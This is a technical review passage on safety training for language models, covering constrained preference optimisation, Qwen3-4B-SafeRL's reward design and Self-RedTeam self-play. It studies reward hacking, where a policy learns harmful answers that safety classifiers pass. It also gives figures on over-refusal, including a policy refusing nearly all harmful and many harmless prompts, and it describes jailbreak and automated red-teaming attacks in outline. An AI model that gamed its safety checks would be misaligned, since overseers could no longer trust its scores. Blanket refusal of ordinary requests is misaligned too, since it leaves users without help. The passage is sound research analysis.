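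Unlike most of these studies, this one checked for over-refusal, using XSTest and human judges. The new policy did slightly better than Safe RLHF's on the safe prompts and correctly refused 191 of the 200 harmful ones, 12 more than Safe RLHF's. Its own cost model counted 241 of its answers to the safe prompts as correct, 16 more than the human judges did. The excess for Safe RLHF's policy was only four. The new policy's larger excess could be a sign of reward hacking, but the cost model overrated Safe RLHF's policy more on the harmful prompts.

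### Why a guarantee about cost is not a guarantee about harm

Harmful answers fall into two groups: those that the cost model flags and those that it passes. With zero as the threshold, this gives

P(harmful) ≤ P(c > 0) + P(harmful and c ≤ 0)

A constraint can reduce the first term on the right, but it doesn't control the second. Pandit and colleagues had people review the 898 answers from their policy that their cost model had passed, and 56 (6.2%) were harmful. If that rate stayed the same, about one answer in 16 would be harmful even if the cost model passed every answer. Further training could raise the rate through reward hacking.

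Testing on held-out prompts does not fix this if the same cost model scores the answers, because the cost model still has the same errors. A policy that has learned to exploit those errors can therefore pass a statistically valid test.

The high-confidence method and RAD also have a problem with the threshold, because both teams trained their cost models only on comparisons, which cannot determine where zero lies. Chittepu and colleagues deliberately left out Safe RLHF's safety-label terms, which they say artificially inflate the costs of harmful answers and deflate those of harmless ones. Without those terms, a result such as "99% safe" means only that 99% of answers scored below a threshold with no fixed relation to harm.

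A developer could get a more meaningful guarantee by having people label a random sample of the finished policy's answers. If they found no harmful answers among 300, the developer could be 95% confident that the harm rate was below 1%. This guarantee would still depend on the annotators' definition of harm and on the prompts being representative, but not on the cost model's accuracy.

### Constraints in preference optimisation

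The methods above, apart from SACPO, sample new answers throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids this by learning from a fixed set of answer pairs. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same prompt, it minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(y_w) / π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π₀(y_l))])

The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

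*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) adds a cost constraint to DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the technique as dual gradient descent, which alternates between improving the policy at a fixed multiplier λ and adjusting λ according to the constraint. Liu and colleagues report higher rewards than a Safe RLHF method under the same constraint. If λ responds to average cost, the method would still have the averaging flaw.

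SafeDPO aims for a hard constraint, under which harmful answers should have no probability at all. The best policy then has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) if y is safe, and 0 if y is harmful

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives a training objective and proves it equivalent to the constrained problem under what it calls mild assumptions. The solution to that problem is the distribution that a perfect safety filter would leave, with more weight on helpful answers. Training requires a safety label for each answer but no separate reward or cost model.

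*BSO* (2026), which proposes another safety training method, explains how SafeDPO uses those labels. If the preferred answer is harmful and the rejected one is safe, SafeDPO swaps them. It also adds a margin Δ for pairs with one safe and one harmful answer, which makes the policy favour the safe answer more strongly. For example, if the expression inside σ is 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31. Subtracting a margin of 2 raises the loss to 1.31, so training still pushes the policy strongly to widen the gap between the two answers. *BSO* criticises the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the original objective.

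In their slides, Kim and colleagues report safety close to 100%, "at the cost of conservativeness", and list XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, among their evaluations. No cost model scores the policy's answers during training, so the policy cannot exploit a cost model's errors, but training also never checks the answers the policy itself would write. SACPO, which also relies on DPO, left Llama-3.2-3B with an average cost of 4.12 in the RePO experiments, well above the limit of zero.

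Since SafeDPO needs only yes-or-no safety labels, a developer could get them from WildGuard or another open classifier. The classifier's mistakes would affect which pairs the method swaps. If the classifier missed a harmful preferred answer, the pair would stay as it was and teach the policy to give harmful answers. If it wrongly flagged a useful answer paired with a refusal, SafeDPO would swap them and teach the policy to refuse a harmless request.

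## Qwen3-4B-SafeRL: a classifier alone against a combined reward

The Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. One version was rewarded only according to the verdicts of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard classifier, and the other according to those verdicts combined with a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the two, and Qwen released the one trained on the combined reward as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

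### The two rewards

Let x be the prompt, t the reasoning and y the final answer. The classifier-only reward is

R = 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both t and y safe
R = 0 otherwise

The "controversial" label counts as not safe here, so this is the classifier's strict mode.

The combined reward adds a helpfulness score h from WorldPM-HelpSteer2, a reward model that scores the answer given the prompt and ignores the reasoning:

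R = min(−10, h) if t or y is unsafe
R = min(−5, h) if neither is unsafe and y is a refusal
R = h otherwise

Qwen3Guard supplies both the safety label and the refusal label. The table applies the two rewards to five possible responses, with invented helpfulness scores.

| Response | Helpfulness h | Classifier-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer | 4 | 0 | −10 |
| Refusal | −2 | 1 | −5 |
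| Refusal after unsafe reasoning | −2 | 0 | −10 |
| Safe, useful answer | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe answer of very poor quality | −7 | 1 | −7 |

The classifier-only reward gives the refusal and the useful answer the same score. The combined reward scores the useful answer 8 points above the refusal, and the refusal 5 points above the unsafe answer.

The numbers −10 and −5 are caps, so no helpfulness score can lift an unsafe answer above −10. If the developer instead subtracted 10 points for an unsafe answer, one with a helpfulness score of 14 would still get 4, more than the useful answer in the table. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for agents that use software tools, includes a baseline that combines a reward of +1 or −1 from Qwen3Guard with a reward for completing the task. If the baseline adds the two rewards, an agent that completes a task unsafely scores higher than one that safely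 declines it whenever the completion reward is more than 2 points.

The caps also discard information. Every unsafe answer with a helpfulness score above −10 earns exactly −10, so making a very harmful answer slightly less harmful doesn't raise its reward. A refusal that gives a reason and points to a helpline earns the same −5 as a curt one if both have helpfulness scores above −5. The caps also don't guarantee the intended order, since the poor safe answer in the table earns less than the refusal. How often this happens depends on the usual range of WorldPM-HelpSteer2's scores, which the Qwen Team does not report.

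The formula for the combined reward also does not define "unsafe". If the term covers only Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" label, a controversial answer receives its full helpfulness score. If it covers controversial answers as well, they receive at most −10. The two versions would train quite different policies, because many answers to harmful prompts are borderline.

### Why the combined reward can move a policy away from refusal

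The Qwen Team trained both policies with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). Like GRPO, GSPO compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, but it limits the update size per answer instead of per token. The table below uses the rewards from the table above to show the advantages for three invented groups of eight answers.

| Group | Answer | Advantage, classifier-only | Advantage, combined |
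|---|---|---|---|
| 3 unsafe, 5 refusals | Unsafe | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| | Refusal | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| 3 unsafe, 4 refusals, 1 useful | Unsafe | −1.29 | −1.01 |
| | Refusal | +0.77 | +0.21 |
| | Useful | +0.77 | +2.18 |
| 4 refusals, 4 useful | Refusal | 0 | −1.00 |
| | Useful | 0 | +1.00 |

When the group contains only unsafe answers and refusals, both rewards push the policy towards refusing by the same amount, because dividing by the standard deviation removes their difference in scale. If the group also contains even one useful answer, that answer receives most of the positive advantage under the combined reward.

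The group with no unsafe answers probably matters most later in training. Once the policy has become safe, the classifier-only reward gives every answer a 1 and training stops, even if most of the answers are refusals. The combined reward continues to favour useful answers over refusals, but only if the policy still sometimes writes a useful answer. A policy that refuses a prompt every time would get eight nearly identical rewards, so it would not learn to answer that prompt.

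### Only harmful prompts

All training prompts came from the two harmful parts of WildJailbreak's training set, direct requests and jailbreaks, so this training included no harmless requests. Qwen's model card for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL describes the refusal term as a moderate penalty for "unnecessary refusals", but the formula in the technical report caps the reward for every refusal. The penalty therefore mostly applied to refusals that many developers would consider correct.

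The combined reward therefore teaches the policy to answer harmful requests safely without refusing. The Qwen Team illustrates this with a prompt that asks how someone might stage a grandmother's fall down the stairs, supposedly for a thriller. The original Qwen3-4B wrote a plot with a mechanism hidden in the staircase and a plan for misleading the investigation. After training, the policy offered advice on motive, red herrings and the consequences for the character, and left out any method. The developers chose this single example, but it shows the behaviour the reward is meant to produce.

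Qwen3Guard's classification determines whether such an answer earns its full helpfulness score. Qwen3Guard's instructions define a refusal as an answer that refuses or "did not comply with the USER's request". An answer that discusses thrillers in general but withholds the method fits neither this definition nor the definition of compliance. If Qwen3Guard labels it a refusal, the answer earns at most −5. The reward therefore favors answers that look compliant, which may be good for users but could also lead to vague answers that only appear to help.

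López-Ávila and colleagues and the WildJailbreak researchers reduced over-refusal by training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Qwen's approach instead penalizes refusal on every training prompt and relies on the lower refusal rate generalizing to harmless prompts. It doesn't directly train the policy to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones.

### Removing prompts with uniform outcomes

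Before training, Qwen3-4B generated eight answers to each prompt, with and without reasoning. The Qwen Team then removed prompts whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, leaving 13,700 training samples with reasoning and 6,700 without.

If a is the probability that one answer is safe, and the answers are independent, a prompt survives with probability

1 − a⁸ − (1 − a)⁸

A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has a 99% chance of being kept. The chance falls to 57% if the model answers safely 90% or 10% of the time, and to 8% at 99% or 1%. The Qwen Team therefore kept mainly prompts on which the model's behaviour varied. SafeChain's rule, which kept a prompt only if all five answers were safe, removed most prompts of this kind.

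For the classifier-only reward, the filter removes little training signal at the start of training, since a group with equal rewards provides none. But it removes the prompts that Qwen3-4B always answered harmfully. Some of these might have become useful later, once training on other prompts had made an occasional safe answer more likely.

The filter suits the combined reward less well, because eight safe answers can include both refusals and useful answers, which the combined reward would score very differently. By removing these prompts, the Qwen Team lost examples that could have taught the policy to refuse less. The filter may also hide some of the classifier's mistakes. If Qwen3Guard applied the safety labels, the filter would have removed any prompt for which it labelled eight harmful answers as safe, but kept prompts where it missed only some of them.

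WildJailbreak's training set has 132,778 harmful prompts. The Qwen Team doesn't state how many of these it sampled answers for. If it used all of them, about 10% had mixed outcomes with reasoning and 5% without, so Qwen3-4B would have behaved consistently on most of them.

### Results

The Qwen Team used judges other than Qwen3Guard for the evaluation, so that a policy would not score well merely because it had learned to satisfy Qwen3Guard. The WildGuard classifier labelled both safety and refusals, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose Qwen model, assessed safety. The test prompts were the 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. All figures are percentages.

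| Policy | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Classifier-only reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Combined reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |
| **With reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 |
| Classifier-only reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| Combined reward | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 |

Training on the classifier alone produced almost perfect safety by refusing nearly everything in the test. The combined reward kept most of the safety gain. It also cut the refusal rate by more than half when the model answered without reasoning, but only slightly when it reasoned first.

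The Qwen Team also tested general ability with Arena-Hard (answers to difficult user requests), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Policy | Arena-Hard | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Classifier-only reward | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
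| Combined reward | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| **With reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Classifier-only reward | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Combined reward | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The combined reward improved the Arena-Hard win rate in both modes, probably because rewarding helpfulness can teach a style that graders like even when all the training prompts are harmful. But the policy's scores on the mathematics, code and science tests fell in five of six comparisons. Most of the drops are small, and AIME has only 30 problems, so a 2-point difference is less than one problem. The drop in GPQA with reasoning, from 55.9% to 51.2%, is harder to dismiss because it would be about nine questions on the commonly used 198-question version. The classifier-only policy also lost 2.8 points on this test, so safety training on the reasoning may be part of the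 cause.

The classifier-only policy kept about nine tenths of its original Arena-Hard win rate when run without reasoning, and it solved mathematics problems as well as before. A policy that refused 97% of ordinary requests would win almost no comparisons, so this one had learned to refuse prompts like those in WildJailbreak rather than all prompts. Neither Arena-Hard nor the other ability tests contain many such prompts, so a developer who checked only general benchmarks could easily have overlooked the problem.

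### What the refusal rate can and cannot establish

The refusal rates above are hard to interpret because the Qwen Team reports only one figure for each policy and doesn't say which prompts it covers.

The refusal rate cannot cover only the 210 harmless prompts with one answer to each. In that case, 11 refusals would give 5.2% and 12 would give 5.7%, so no number of refusals would give 5.3%. The same is true of 6.5% and 96.6%. The rate must therefore cover the 2,000 harmful prompts, either alone or together with the harmless ones, unless the researchers averaged several answers per prompt.

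If the refusal rate covers only the harmful prompts, the experiment doesn't measure over-refusal. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, it limits how many harmless prompts each policy could have refused. A rate of 96.6% means about 2,135 refusals, and only 2,000 of the prompts were harmful, so the policy must have refused at least about 135 harmless ones.

| Policy | Refusals out of 2,210 | Share of harmless prompts refused |
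|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 285 | 0% to 100% |
| Classifier-only reward | 2,135 | 64% to 100% |
| Combined reward | 117 | 0% to 56% |
| **With reasoning** | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 144 | 0% to 69% |
| Classifier-only reward | 2,104 | 50% to 100% |
| Combined reward | 137 | 0% to 65% |

On this reading, the classifier-only reward clearly caused severe over-refusal. The rate of at least 64% is worse than the 54.4% in the WildJailbreak experiments after fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone. The result for the combined reward is much less certain. A refusal rate of 5.3% would be excellent if all the refused prompts were harmful and very poor if they were all harmless. The second case is unlikely, since models usually refuse harmful requests more often, but the published figures don't exclude it. They also don't show that over-refusal fell during training.

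A low combined rate isn't necessarily desirable either, because a policy that refused all the harmful prompts and no others would have a rate of about 90%, closer to the failed policy's rate than to the successful one's. Without reasoning, the combined-reward policy refused at most 117 of the 2,000 harmful prompts, or about 6%. Whether that is good depends on how it responded to the harmful prompts it didn't refuse.

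Reporting safety and over-refusal separately would have required no new data. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses the same test set but counts the 2,000 harmful prompts towards safety and the 210 harmless ones towards over-refusal. It also uses four other sets of harmless prompts, including XSTest and 1,319 difficult prompts from OR-Bench. However, its judge is Qwen3Guard, so repeating that evaluation on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL would mean scoring the model with the classifier used to train it.

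### Why the two safety judges disagree

When the combined-reward policy answered without reasoning, WildGuard rated 98.1% of its answers safe and Qwen3-235B rated 86.5% safe. The gap of 11.6 points is about 256 of 2,210 answers. With reasoning, the gap is 14.0 points. For the classifier-only policy, the gap is only 0.3 points, because judges rarely disagree about a plain refusal.

Qwen3-235B may simply be stricter than WildGuard. It had already rated the original Qwen3-4B 17.2 points lower, and the gap narrowed to 11.6 points during training. But the share of answers judged harmful fell by 95% according to WildGuard (from 35.3% to 1.9%) and by only 74% according to Qwen3-235B (from 52.5% to 13.5%).

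The remaining answers may therefore be ones that safety classifiers tend to miss. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are both fine-tuned classifiers and may share some weaknesses. If so, reinforcement learning could have taught the policy to write harmful answers that both classify as safe, which would be reward hacking.

In a useful comparison from the technical report, the Qwen Team used Qwen3-4B without further training and monitored its output with a version of Qwen3Guard that checks each token as the model generates it. When the monitor detected harmful content, the system deleted the recent text and steered the model to continue more safely, with up to five attempts. The table gives the percentage of safe answers according to each judge, and the number of answers WildGuard flagged for every 100 that Qwen3-235B flagged.

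| Policy | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | WildGuard flags per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.5 | 64.7 | 67 |
| Monitored | 85.7 | 95.7 | 30 |
| Combined reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 14 |
| **With reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.8 | 59.0 | 73 |
| Monitored | 72.0 | 88.9 | 40 |
| Combined reward | 83.4 | 97.4 | 16 |

Monitoring alone also made the two judges diverge, even though the policy had no chance to learn the classifier's weaknesses. Removing the answers that one classifier detects leaves those it misses, and another classifier is likely to miss many of the same ones. This selection effect could explain much of the gap after training. The ratio fell further with the combined reward, as we would expect from reward hacking, but this is not strong evidence because the two systems use different versions of the classifier and steering also changes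 the answers.

Without reasoning, monitoring nearly matched the trained policy: Qwen3-235B judged 85.7% of responses safe with monitoring and 86.5% with the trained policy. Monitoring delayed responses by about 70 tokens on average, and the Qwen Team reports no refusal rate for it. With reasoning, the trained policy did clearly better than monitoring.

The undefined "unsafe" label may explain the trained policy's gap more simply. If controversial answers earned their full helpfulness score, training would have rewarded the policy for writing them, and a strict judge would flag some of them. Qwen3-235B could also be wrong about part of the 13.5%, since a general-purpose model may classify any discussion of a dangerous subject as harmful. It is also not fully independent of Qwen3Guard, because an earlier version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. But shared labels should make Qwen3-235B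 more likely to pass answers that Qwen3Guard passes, so they do not explain why it was the stricter of the two. Human labels for a sample of the disputed answers would resolve most of these questions, but the Qwen Team reports none.

### Missing comparisons and independent tests

The combined reward added a helpfulness score and a cap on refusals at the same time. The Qwen Team did not test either addition alone, so it is unclear whether the refusal cap was necessary. Refusals usually score poorly for helpfulness, so the helpfulness score alone might have prevented the collapse into refusal. There is also no run with a weighted sum in place of the caps, and none that includes harmless prompts. The comparison covers one small model and gives no range across repeated runs, although the rise in refusals under the classifier-only reward is far too large to be chance.

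There seem to be no independent tests of the released model. Its discussion page on Hugging Face, which hosts the download, had only one entry in June 2026, an edit to the model card. A larger comparison may include the model in a table without highlighting it. Anyone can download the model, so other researchers could directly measure how often it refuses WildJailbreak's 210 harmless prompts.

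## Self-RedTeam: rewarding refusal only when the prompt is harmful

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL's combined reward penalises every refusal, even of a harmful request. A developer can instead label the prompt and the answer, and reward refusal only when the prompt is harmful. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward in Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one model to write test prompts and answer them.

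### One model in two roles

Each round starts with a direct request from WildJailbreak, either harmful or harmless. As the writer, the model turns it into a more elaborate prompt. The rewrite should make a harmful request harder to recognise or a harmless one look suspicious, without changing whether the request is harmful. The same model then answers the new prompt. WildGuard labels the exchange, and reinforcement learning updates the shared parameters for both roles. As the answers become safer, rewrites that used to work stop working, so the training prompts keep changing.

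The writer's reward is the opposite of the answering role's, plus a bonus if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same harmfulness label as the original. Without this bonus, the writer could drift towards producing mostly harmful or mostly harmless prompts.

In both roles, the model reasons before writing its output. This reasoning is hidden from the other role and from WildGuard, so harmful reasoning is not penalised as long as the final answer is safe. The Qwen Team, by contrast, had Qwen3Guard check the reasoning too.

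The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, needs only one answer per prompt because it compares each reward with the rest of the batch. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the policy would learn nothing from a group of identical refusals of a harmless prompt. With REINFORCE++, each of those refusals can still score below the batch average, in which case training makes that refusal less likely.

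### A reward built from three labels

The reward uses all three of WildGuard's labels: harmful prompt, harmful answer and refusal. The answering role gains *a* points for a harmless answer and loses *a* points for a harmful one. It also gains *b* points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses *b* points for refusing a harmless prompt or answering a harmful one. A further reward, not shown in the table, covers whether the reasoning and answer follow the required format.

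| Prompt | Answer | Content | Refusal | Total | Total if a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +a | +b | a + b | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer, no refusal | +a | −b | a − b | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −a | −b | −a − b | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +a | −b | a − b | 0 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +a | +b | a + b | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −a | +b | b − a | 0 |

For a harmless prompt, a safe answer earns 2b more than a refusal. For a harmful prompt, a refusal earns 2b more than a safe alternative, which is the opposite of what the Qwen Team wanted. If a user asked how to stage a fall for a thriller and WildGuard labelled the request harmful, a plain refusal would earn more than advice on plot and character.

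The reward also doesn't include a helpfulness score, so a vague answer to a harmless question gets the same reward as an excellent one, provided WildGuard doesn't label it a refusal.

The prompt label determines the sign of the refusal term, so if WildGuard mistakes a suspicious-looking but harmless prompt for a harmful one, the policy earns more by refusing it. The writer's bonus discourages such prompts, since their label differs from the original's, but cannot rule them out. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same reward with separate models for the two roles. In its formula, the refusal term depends on the original request, not the rewritten one, so a misleading rewrite can't reverse the sign. However, the label is wrong whenever rewriting changes the request's intent.

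### Why half of the prompts are harmless

If every training prompt were harmful, a policy that always refused would earn the maximum reward. With a = b = 1 and equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a policy that always refuses earns an average of 1, while one that refuses only the harmful prompts earns an average of 2. In general, always refusing lowers the average reward by 2b times the share of harmless prompts.

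Liu and colleagues therefore drew 26,000 direct requests from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. The writer rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the answering role unchanged. The policy thus trains on roughly equal numbers of the four prompt types in WildJailbreak: direct harmful, disguised harmful, plain harmless, and harmless but suspicious-looking.

### Results for five models

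Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B and an "abliterated" version of the Llama model, which had lost nearly all its tendency to refuse. They mixed ordinary fine-tuning data into the training. The table gives percentages before and after training. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the win rate against a stronger model's answers, adjusted for length.

| Model | WildGuardTest attacks succeeding | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | XSTest safe prompts answered | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
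|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 36.5 → 24.5 | 86.6 → 53.9 | 87.2 → 89.0 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.10 → 21.16 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 30.3 → 17.9 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.43 → 34.93 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 16.9 → 8.0 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 95.6 → 96.3 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.91 → 38.09 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 23.7 → 9.4 | 67.5 → 21.4 | 92.4 → 94.9 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.74 → 21.41 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B, abliterated | 47.8 → 13.8 | 99.1 → 24.0 | 98.8 → 92.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.70 → 16.34 |

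Harm fell substantially in every model. On XSTest, over-refusal fell in the four ordinary models, but all five answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless jailbreak-style prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 6.4% of these prompts, up from 1.6%, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by about an eighth.

The abliterated model shows that the method can instil refusal almost from scratch, but with more over-refusal. The model ended up refusing about a fifth of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts. Its results also varied between checkpoints. Across eight of them, compliance with these prompts was 80.6 ± 7.1% and attack success on WildJailbreak was 24.0 ± 8.1%.

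The Qwen models still gave harmful answers to between 37% and 54% of WildJailbreak's harmful test prompts. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL did much better on the same test set, but its training prompts included WildJailbreak's jailbreaks. Self-RedTeam used only WildJailbreak's direct requests and had to generate its own disguised versions of them.

### What the ordinary data and the reasoning step contribute

The ordinary data consist of 15,000 harmless WildJailbreak prompts and 15,000 prompts from HelpSteer3, a general instruction dataset. The starting model answered them, then wrote reasoning that could have led to each answer. Liu and colleagues used classifiers to remove harmful answers and mistaken refusals, which made up less than 3% of the total, and trained on the rest alongside the reinforcement learning. The next table compares versions of the method, in percentages.

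| Training | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered | XSTest safe prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5, 14B** | | | | |
| None | 74.2 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 36.91 |
| Self-play, no reasoning, no ordinary data | 30.8 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 37.73 |
| Self-play with reasoning | 27.2 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 20.99 |
| Self-play with reasoning and ordinary data | 37.2 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 38.09 |
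| **Llama-3.1, 8B** | | | | |
| None | 67.5 | 98.4 | 92.4 | 24.74 |
| Self-play, no reasoning, no ordinary data | 2.4 | 52.8 | 98.5 | 23.33 |
| Self-play with reasoning | 14.0 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 17.68 |
| Self-play with reasoning and ordinary data | 21.4 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 21.41 |

Without the ordinary data, the 14-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 36.91 to 20.99, but the version with neither ordinary data nor reasoning scored 37.73. Safety training reduced helpfulness only when the model had to learn a new reasoning format from safety prompts alone. The ordinary data probably help because they demonstrate that format on everyday requests.

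IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as length limits, shows a similar pattern. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 80.4% before training, 79.9% after self-play without reasoning and 69.1% after self-play with it. Adding the ordinary data raised the last score only to 74.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change. Wen and colleagues also found that enforcing a reasoning format on the answering model reduced its general ability, so they reward the format only in the model that writes prompts.

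On Llama, adding the reasoning step raised the share of harmless jailbreak-style prompts that the model answered from 52.8% to 85.2%. Adding the ordinary data raised it by another 8.4 points, to 93.6%. Liu and colleagues compare the 52.8% with the full method's 93.6%, so their comparison combines the effects of reasoning and data. On the Qwen model, reasoning made almost no difference to compliance.

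The ordinary data also made both models less safe. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose by 10 points for Qwen and 7.4 points for Llama, so developers who add such data to protect helpfulness can expect to lose some of the safety gain.

XSTest again did not detect the over-refusal. The version that refused nearly half of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts had the highest XSTest compliance in the table, at 98.5%. Liu and colleagues saw the reverse when they tested latent adversarial training, a different safety method, on the same Llama model. The resulting model answered 82.4% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts but only 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, so developers need both kinds of test to detect over-refusal.

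### Fixed prompts against self-play

To test whether evolving prompts help, Liu and colleagues also trained the models only to answer, using a fixed set of prompts. The table compares the two approaches, each with reasoning and ordinary data. The first four result columns give attack success rates. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona without restrictions.

| Model | WildGuardTest, fixed → self-play | WildJailbreak, fixed → self-play | HarmBench attacks, fixed → self-play | DAN, fixed → self-play | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered, fixed → self-play |
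|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 30.0 → 24.5 | 65.5 → 53.9 | 19.3 → 17.8 | 32.8 → 33.0 | 98.5 → 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 20.2 → 17.9 | 56.6 → 48.9 | 15.9 → 16.1 | 21.4 → 22.2 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 12.2 → 8.0 | 50.5 → 37.2 | 8.4 → 6.4 | 10.4 → 10.6 | 98.8 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 10.2 → 9.4 | 25.9 → 21.4 | 13.7 → 14.4 | 23.0 → 23.9 | 94.1 → 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B, abliterated | 25.1 → 13.8 | 43.2 → 24.0 | 26.0 → 22.1 | 45.2 → 39.6 | 89.4 → 80.6 |

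Self-play reduced attack success for every model on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, both from WildGuard's developers. On HarmBench, results were mixed, and on DAN, self-play was slightly worse for four of the five models. It also made every model somewhat less likely to comply with harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude that adapting to an evolving opponent produces more robust defences, but on the tests from other developers, only the abliterated model's results clearly support that.

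The fixed-prompt policies also apparently trained without any disguised prompts, because all 26,000 starting prompts are direct requests and only the writer turns them into jailbreaks. The earlier fine-tuning experiments on WildJailbreak showed that training on direct prompts alone gives little protection against its jailbreaks. Much of self-play's advantage may therefore come from having disguised prompts at all, rather than from the prompts evolving. A fixed set that included WildJailbreak's jailbreaks and their harmless counterparts would be a fairer baseline.

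Self-play produced more varied prompts than training a writer against a fixed model. GPT-4o sorted samples from both methods into 35 known tactics. The most common tactic made up 29.8% of the self-play prompts, compared with 86.3% of the prompts from the writer trained against a fixed model.

One drawback of sharing parameters between the roles is that every update to one role changes the other. Llama-3.1-8B refused 25.3% of its rewriting tasks, while the Qwen models refused at most 0.11%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's stronger initial tendency to refuse, which carried over into the writing role. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue that sharing parameters weakens the competition between the roles more generally, because the model can end up writing prompts that it already handles. They instead freeze the base model and train a small,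 separate set of parameters for each role. They report that this matches or exceeds Self-RedTeam's safety on several benchmarks, with the clearest gains on smaller models.

### Are the gains specific to WildGuard?

Liu and colleagues used WildGuard both to provide the training reward and to score much of the evaluation. They give three arguments that the policy did not merely learn to satisfy WildGuard.

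The most direct check for exploitation of WildGuard's errors was to train with a different classifier. The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard and again evaluated the result with WildGuard. Attack success was lower than for the WildGuard-trained policy, at 15.6% instead of 17.9% on WildGuardTest and 44.1% instead of 48.9% on WildJailbreak. Of nine scores on harmful prompts, eight improved and one stayed the same. If the original policy had gained mainly by exploiting WildGuard's errors, it should have scored better than the retrained policy when WildGuard was the evaluator.

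The swap also made the policy slightly more cautious. Compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 96.0% to 94.9%, almost exactly the starting model's level, and compliance with harmless jailbreak-style prompts fell from 97.9% to 97.6%. More importantly, the swap is evidence against errors specific to WildGuard, but not against errors that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard share.

Other judges provide stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues ran three automated attacks on the Qwen models. HarmBench's classifier scored PAIR and AutoDAN, which search for a single effective prompt, and GPT-4o scored X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns. On the 7-billion-parameter model, PAIR's success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% and AutoDAN's from 55.5% to 33.6%. Both are relative reductions of about 39%, close to the 41% that WildGuard measured on WildGuardTest. The prompts differ, but such similar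 reductions would be unlikely if most of the gain came from exploiting WildGuard's errors.

X-Teaming's success rate against the same model fell only from 88% to 80%, or from 44 to 40 of the 50 requests tested, and the drop could be due to chance. These tests also did not include the Llama models or harmless prompts.

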